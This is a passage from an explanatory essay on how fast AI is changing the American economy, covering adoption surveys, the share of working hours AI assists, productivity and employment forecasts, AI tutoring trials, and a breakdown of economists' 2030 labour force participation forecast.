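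The correction also applies only to the kinds of claims Todd scored, which were mostly about AI's capabilities and revenue. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. A good record of predicting capabilities is weak evidence for that claim, because unemployment depends on the decisions of millions of employers whom Anthropic does not control.

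### How many people use it at work

In May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 percent in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Other surveys give figures from about 6 percent to nearly 90 percent, and nearly all the difference comes from what they count.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
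| Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function, McKinsey | Nearly 90 percent | May–June 2026 |
| Workers whose employer uses AI, Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78 percent | November 2025 |
| Businesses that paid for AI that month, Ramp | 55.9 percent | September 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45 percent | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2 percent | April–June 2026 |
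| Businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks, Census Bureau | 24.6 percent | September–October 2026 |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job every day | 12 percent | November 2025 |
| Working hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3 percent | April–June 2026 |

The largest gap is between the share of firms that use AI and the share of workers who do. Suppose a country has one firm with 1,000 staff and 99 firms with 10 staff each, and that the big firm and 20 of the small ones use AI. Then 21 percent of firms have adopted it, but 60 percent of workers are employed by those firms. If half the staff at those firms use it, 30 percent of all workers do. America is a little like this. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but 56 percent of employment, and they also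 use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows the same effect within the Census survey. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of staff.

According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), McKinsey's figure comes from 1,719 people who answered for their organisations, more than a third of whom work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so it is weak evidence about ordinary small businesses. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, records actual payments, which are better evidence than survey answers. But its sample consists of its own customers, and it misses anyone using a free tool. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless opens by claiming that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, and only later refers readers to notes on how well Ramp's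 index represents the country.

Even surveys that ask about the same thing can disagree. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly, while the survey behind the 45 percent figure had already found 35 percent in November 2025. Gallup's headline figure of half of all employees counts anyone who used AI in some form during a year, according to *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (Tom's Hardware).

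Another error is to treat the Census series as continuous even though the survey question has changed. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls that in September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large companies using AI less. The Census Bureau widened its question two months later. Under the new wording, use among firms with at least 250 staff rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October. The apparent decline was a pause at most, like the one that misled mobile phone forecasters around 1990. The wording changed again on 19 October. After an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", so a jump or dip this winter may reflect the new wording rather than a change in adoption.

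Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have held up well. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys from December to May, between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Use was still below that in the spring, but by early October it had reached 24.6 percent, slightly more than the firms had expected, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Census data.

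### How much they use it

People who use AI at work use it for a small share of their working time. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of employed adults used it for work in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of working hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, that is 16 percent of their working time, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Executives use it even less, averaging 1.5 hours a week in a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in four countries (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

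Equitable Growth describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of the tasks in those occupations are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Similarly, 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three functions or fewer.

Shallow use of generative AI might be an early stage or a lasting limit. People who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests an early stage, since a novelty effect would make use decline over time. Part of the difference may be because the most enthusiastic people started first.

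In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts for forecasts, and the median expert expected AI to assist 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. This forecast can be scored against a St. Louis Fed study or a similar one that a panel will choose. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the experts' forecasts for earlier years as 4 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2027. The 2025 forecast implied almost no change from late 2024, when the share was already 4.1 percent. Todd reports that the share was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025.

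The share rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about seven quarters, a growth rate of roughly 28 percent a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 19 percent by the end of 2030, almost exactly what the experts expected. If it instead gains the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 12 percent. Both paths pass 8 percent during 2027 and are about one point apart at the end of that year, so the 2027 figure may not show which path is right.

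### Productivity

Economists usually measure what a technology adds to an economy by growth in *total factor productivity*, the amount of output that a given quantity of labour and equipment produces. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, and it also rises when workers get more equipment. Forecasts of AI's contribution use one or the other, so the figures in the table are only roughly comparable. All except the Goldman Sachs figure come from Karger and colleagues' review.

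| Forecast | Measure | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity | About 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Productivity and GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 | About 0.15 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.5 to 1.3 points |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
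| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | American labour productivity, for ten years after wide adoption | About 1.5 points |

The lowest of these forecasts is that AI will make the economy 0.7 percent more productive over ten years, and the highest is about 16 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who made the lowest, estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist tasks worth about 4.6 percent of the economy and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.66 percent. He thought most of the tasks AI could affect were either of low value or ones it could not yet do reliably.

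By this method, if AI proved worth using for three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4 percent over ten years, or 0.4 points a year, which is the bottom of the OECD's range. Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, and the capability forecasts of that time turned out far too low, so his figure for the share of tasks where AI is worth using probably needs to rise. But the workplace figures that make adoption look shallow are a reason not to raise it too quickly.

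Another estimate comes from the survey behind the FRED figures, in which workers reported that AI saved them 1.6 percent of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the spring of 2026. If every saved hour had gone into extra output of the same value, AI would have added about a third of a point a year to labour productivity growth. That is roughly five times Acemoglu's figure and less than a quarter of Goldman's. It is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because workers may overestimate the savings or spend the time on something other than work. However, it leaves out software that runs without a worker present.

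About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no impact on productivity or employment at their own firms over the past three years. The same executives expect it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or nearly half a point a year. Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI well, but they control that decision. Most have not yet seen the productivity gains they are forecasting, so this prediction deserves less trust.

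Official statistics can rule out some claims but can't yet show which of the cautious forecasts is right. American total factor productivity grew by an average of about 0.97 percent a year over the five years to 2025. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 points would raise that to 1.04 percent, a difference too small to detect. An extra 1.5 points would be easy to detect, but Goldman's ten-year forecast period begins only once adoption is widespread, and a technology that assists 6 percent of working hours has arguably not reached that point. Personal computers and the Internet arguably added 0.65 points a year in the late 1990s, long after most offices had bought computers.

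### Jobs

The official survey evidence shows little effect of AI on employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question about how AI had affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. In early 2024, 2.8 percent of respondents said AI had increased it and 2.6 percent said AI had decreased it. Two years later, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change. These are presumably percentages of firms using AI, because only about 5 percent of all firms used it in the first round, fewer than the 5.4 percent that reported a change.

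The answers were similar for large and small firms, which makes it less likely that they miss an effect concentrated in a few big employers. But a firm that cuts 10,000 jobs counts the same as one that cuts a single job. Managers may also overlook people their firms would otherwise have hired, and one would expect those losses to come first.

According to the review by Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, since firms that don't use a technology shouldn't be replacing people with it. Another study found that the mix of occupations had barely changed, and a fourth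 found that employment in exposed industries had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen.

An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do a large part of its tasks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that exposure is highest among well-paid workers such as programmers and engineers, for whom AI could do about half the work. Equitable Growth compared exposure scores with actual AI use. The scores explained roughly half of the variation in use between occupations, but they were badly wrong about some. The predicted rate of use among medical secretaries was 61 percent, but the actual rate was 16.8 percent. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 percent used AI, about twice the predicted rate. A study that finds job losses in exposed occupations may therefore include occupations where few people use AI.

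Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect jobs over the next three years. Executives expect it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Even the executives' figure is much smaller than the 10 to 20 percent unemployment rate Amodei warned of. If the cut grew tenfold over three more years, it would still be only 7 percent of jobs at these firms.

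### AI tutors

In April 2023 Bill Gates told an education conference in San Diego that AI chatbots would be helping children with reading and writing within 18 months, and that AI would eventually be as good a tutor as any human. The first prediction had a deadline of October 2024. By then chatbots could explain a text or comment on an essay, and many pupils used them, so Gates was right about the technology and its adoption.

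Trials of whether AI helps pupils learn have had mixed results. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. Compared with the students without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without AI. Those with the hints did 127 percent better in practice and about the same in the exam. A company that measured only the practice sessions could have wrongly reported a large gain in learning.

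Other trials found gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports that 194 Harvard physics students, who each took one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in class, learned about twice as much with the tutor. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluates a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided secondary pupils in using a chatbot. Pupils in the programme scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not. The programme ran in the summer of 2024, within Gates's 18 months, and is the best evidence in his favour. But none of the three trials involved young children learning to read, and all were too short to rule out a novelty effect.

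The Nigerian result resembles that of radio mathematics in Nicaragua, where lessons designed for poorly supplied classrooms also worked. In both cases the teacher had a set part in the lesson, as one would expect from Cuban's account of classrooms. The Nigerian result is much weaker evidence about what happens when a school gives every pupil a login and leaves teachers to find a use for it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

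The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as slowly as electricity did. Their main argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that better models do not change much by themselves. Somebody has to build useful products from them, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work, change their rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Each step has its own speed, and better AI mostly speeds up the first.

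The workplace evidence fits this pattern rather well. AI went from failing most FrontierMath problems to solving 94 percent of them in under two years, while the share of working hours it assisted rose by about two percentage points. Medical secretaries use it far less than their tasks would suggest, and Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in their work. Economists in the Chicago Fed survey cited slow adoption more often than any other reason for their modest forecasts, noting that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity.

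In the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says transformative effects will come "over decades". On this view, the economy of 2030 should look familiar. Work would change within many jobs, but total employment would change little.

The opposing argument is that AI doesn't face several of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Factories had to buy electric motors and often rebuild around them, while a company that pays for AI gets a better model every few months on the computers it already has. AI systems also help develop their successors by writing code and running experiments. An AI agent can do some of the reorganising that adoption requires, by learning a firm's procedures, connecting its software and checking the results. If that works, firms could use AI for reorganisation, which was the slowest step in electrification.

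Organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also matter less than they seem to, because new ones can take their place. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, and Allen cites evidence that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily stay gradual or resemble those of past technologies.

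*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts dates on this view. In its scenario, AI far surpasses human researchers by the end of 2027 and transforms the economy soon afterwards. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. If that pace continues, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 36 to 46 months, ending between spring 2028 and early 2029. Anyone who holds this view should therefore expect the world to be very different in 2030, and should lose a lot of confidence in the view if it isn't.

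Both sides can explain why AI capabilities are improving quickly while the economy barely changes. They disagree about what will happen when AI gets much better. Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist still forecast growth of only 3.3 percent a year for 2025 to 2029, compared with 2.5 percent without that assumption. They also found that experts disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because of their beliefs about how soon it would arrive. So impressive new models alone will not persuade many economists. Stronger evidence would be a large, old organisation handing over much of its work to AI within a year or two, but so far the data on hours and functions show few signs of that.

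The normal-technology view is also hard to test, because almost any slow start is compatible with it. Its supporters could make it testable by saying what rate of adoption would count against it. A reasonable threshold might be AI use in half of all working hours by 2030, almost three times what the expert panel expects.

### One forecast for 2030 taken apart

In the forecasts Karger and colleagues published in March 2026, the median economist expects the *labour force participation rate*, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, to be 61.0 percent at the beginning of 2030. The rate was 62.6 percent in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. The government publishes it every month, so the forecast will be easy to check.

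Most of the expected fall is due to population ageing rather than AI. The economists also gave forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow, the median forecast is 61.5 percent, so only half a point of the expected fall depends on AI, or about 1.35 million of roughly 270 million adults. The rate fell by more than half a point in the 13 months to February 2026.

The scenarios make it possible to test how much the first link matters. On average, the economists gave a 38.6 percent chance to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid, and their median for rapid progress was 59.3 percent. The overall forecast then implies about 61.1 percent for moderate progress:

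0.386 × 61.5 + 0.474 × 61.1 + 0.140 × 59.3 ≈ 61.0

This calculation is rough, since it combines average probabilities with median forecasts. Suppose the mathematical results of 2026 persuade someone to change the chances to 10, 40 and 50 percent. The forecast becomes 6.15 + 24.44 + 29.65, or about 60.2 percent. Raising the chance of rapid progress from one in seven to one in two changes the forecast by less than one percentage point.

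The last link, from AI progress to employment, matters far more. Assuming rapid progress, the economists' combined 10th to 90th percentile range for labour force participation in 2030 is 53.1 to 64.4 percent. The low end would mean that more than 20 million people had left the labour force, while the high end would put participation above its current level. Someone who wants to improve on the 61.0 percent forecast should therefore spend less time on the next model release and more on what employers do with the models they have.

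The table lists evidence that should change a reader's confidence that AI will lower participation by at least half a point by 2030. The 60 percent mark for large firms is a judgement, and the 8 percent figure comes from the expert panel.

| Link | Where it stands | Would raise confidence | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI solves research problems in mathematics | AI finishes five-day software jobs as cheaply and reliably as people | Gains stay in mathematics and coding |
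| Adoption | 41 percent of firms with at least 250 staff | Over 60 percent by the end of 2027 | No rise for a year, apart from changes in wording |
| Use | 6.3 percent of working hours | Well over 8 percent in 2027 | Under 8 percent in 2027 |
| Impact | About as many firms report job gains from AI as job losses | Losses clearly outnumber gains, and participation falls among people aged 25 to 54 | The two stay level, and only older people leave work |

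People aged 25 to 54 are the most useful group to watch because few of them retire, so ageing can't explain much of a fall in their labour force participation. A recession could, but it would usually also affect industries that hardly use AI.

The headline forecast could be wrong even if the other three links go as the economists expect. Covid-19 cut participation from 63.3 to 60.1 percent in two months in 2020, and a pandemic or a sharp change in immigration before 2030 would outweigh a half-point change. Scoring the forecast also requires first deciding which of the three scenarios came about. Under the rapid-progress scenario, the forecast is 59.3 percent, so an actual rate of 61.0 percent would mean that the economists had overestimated the effect of AI on work.
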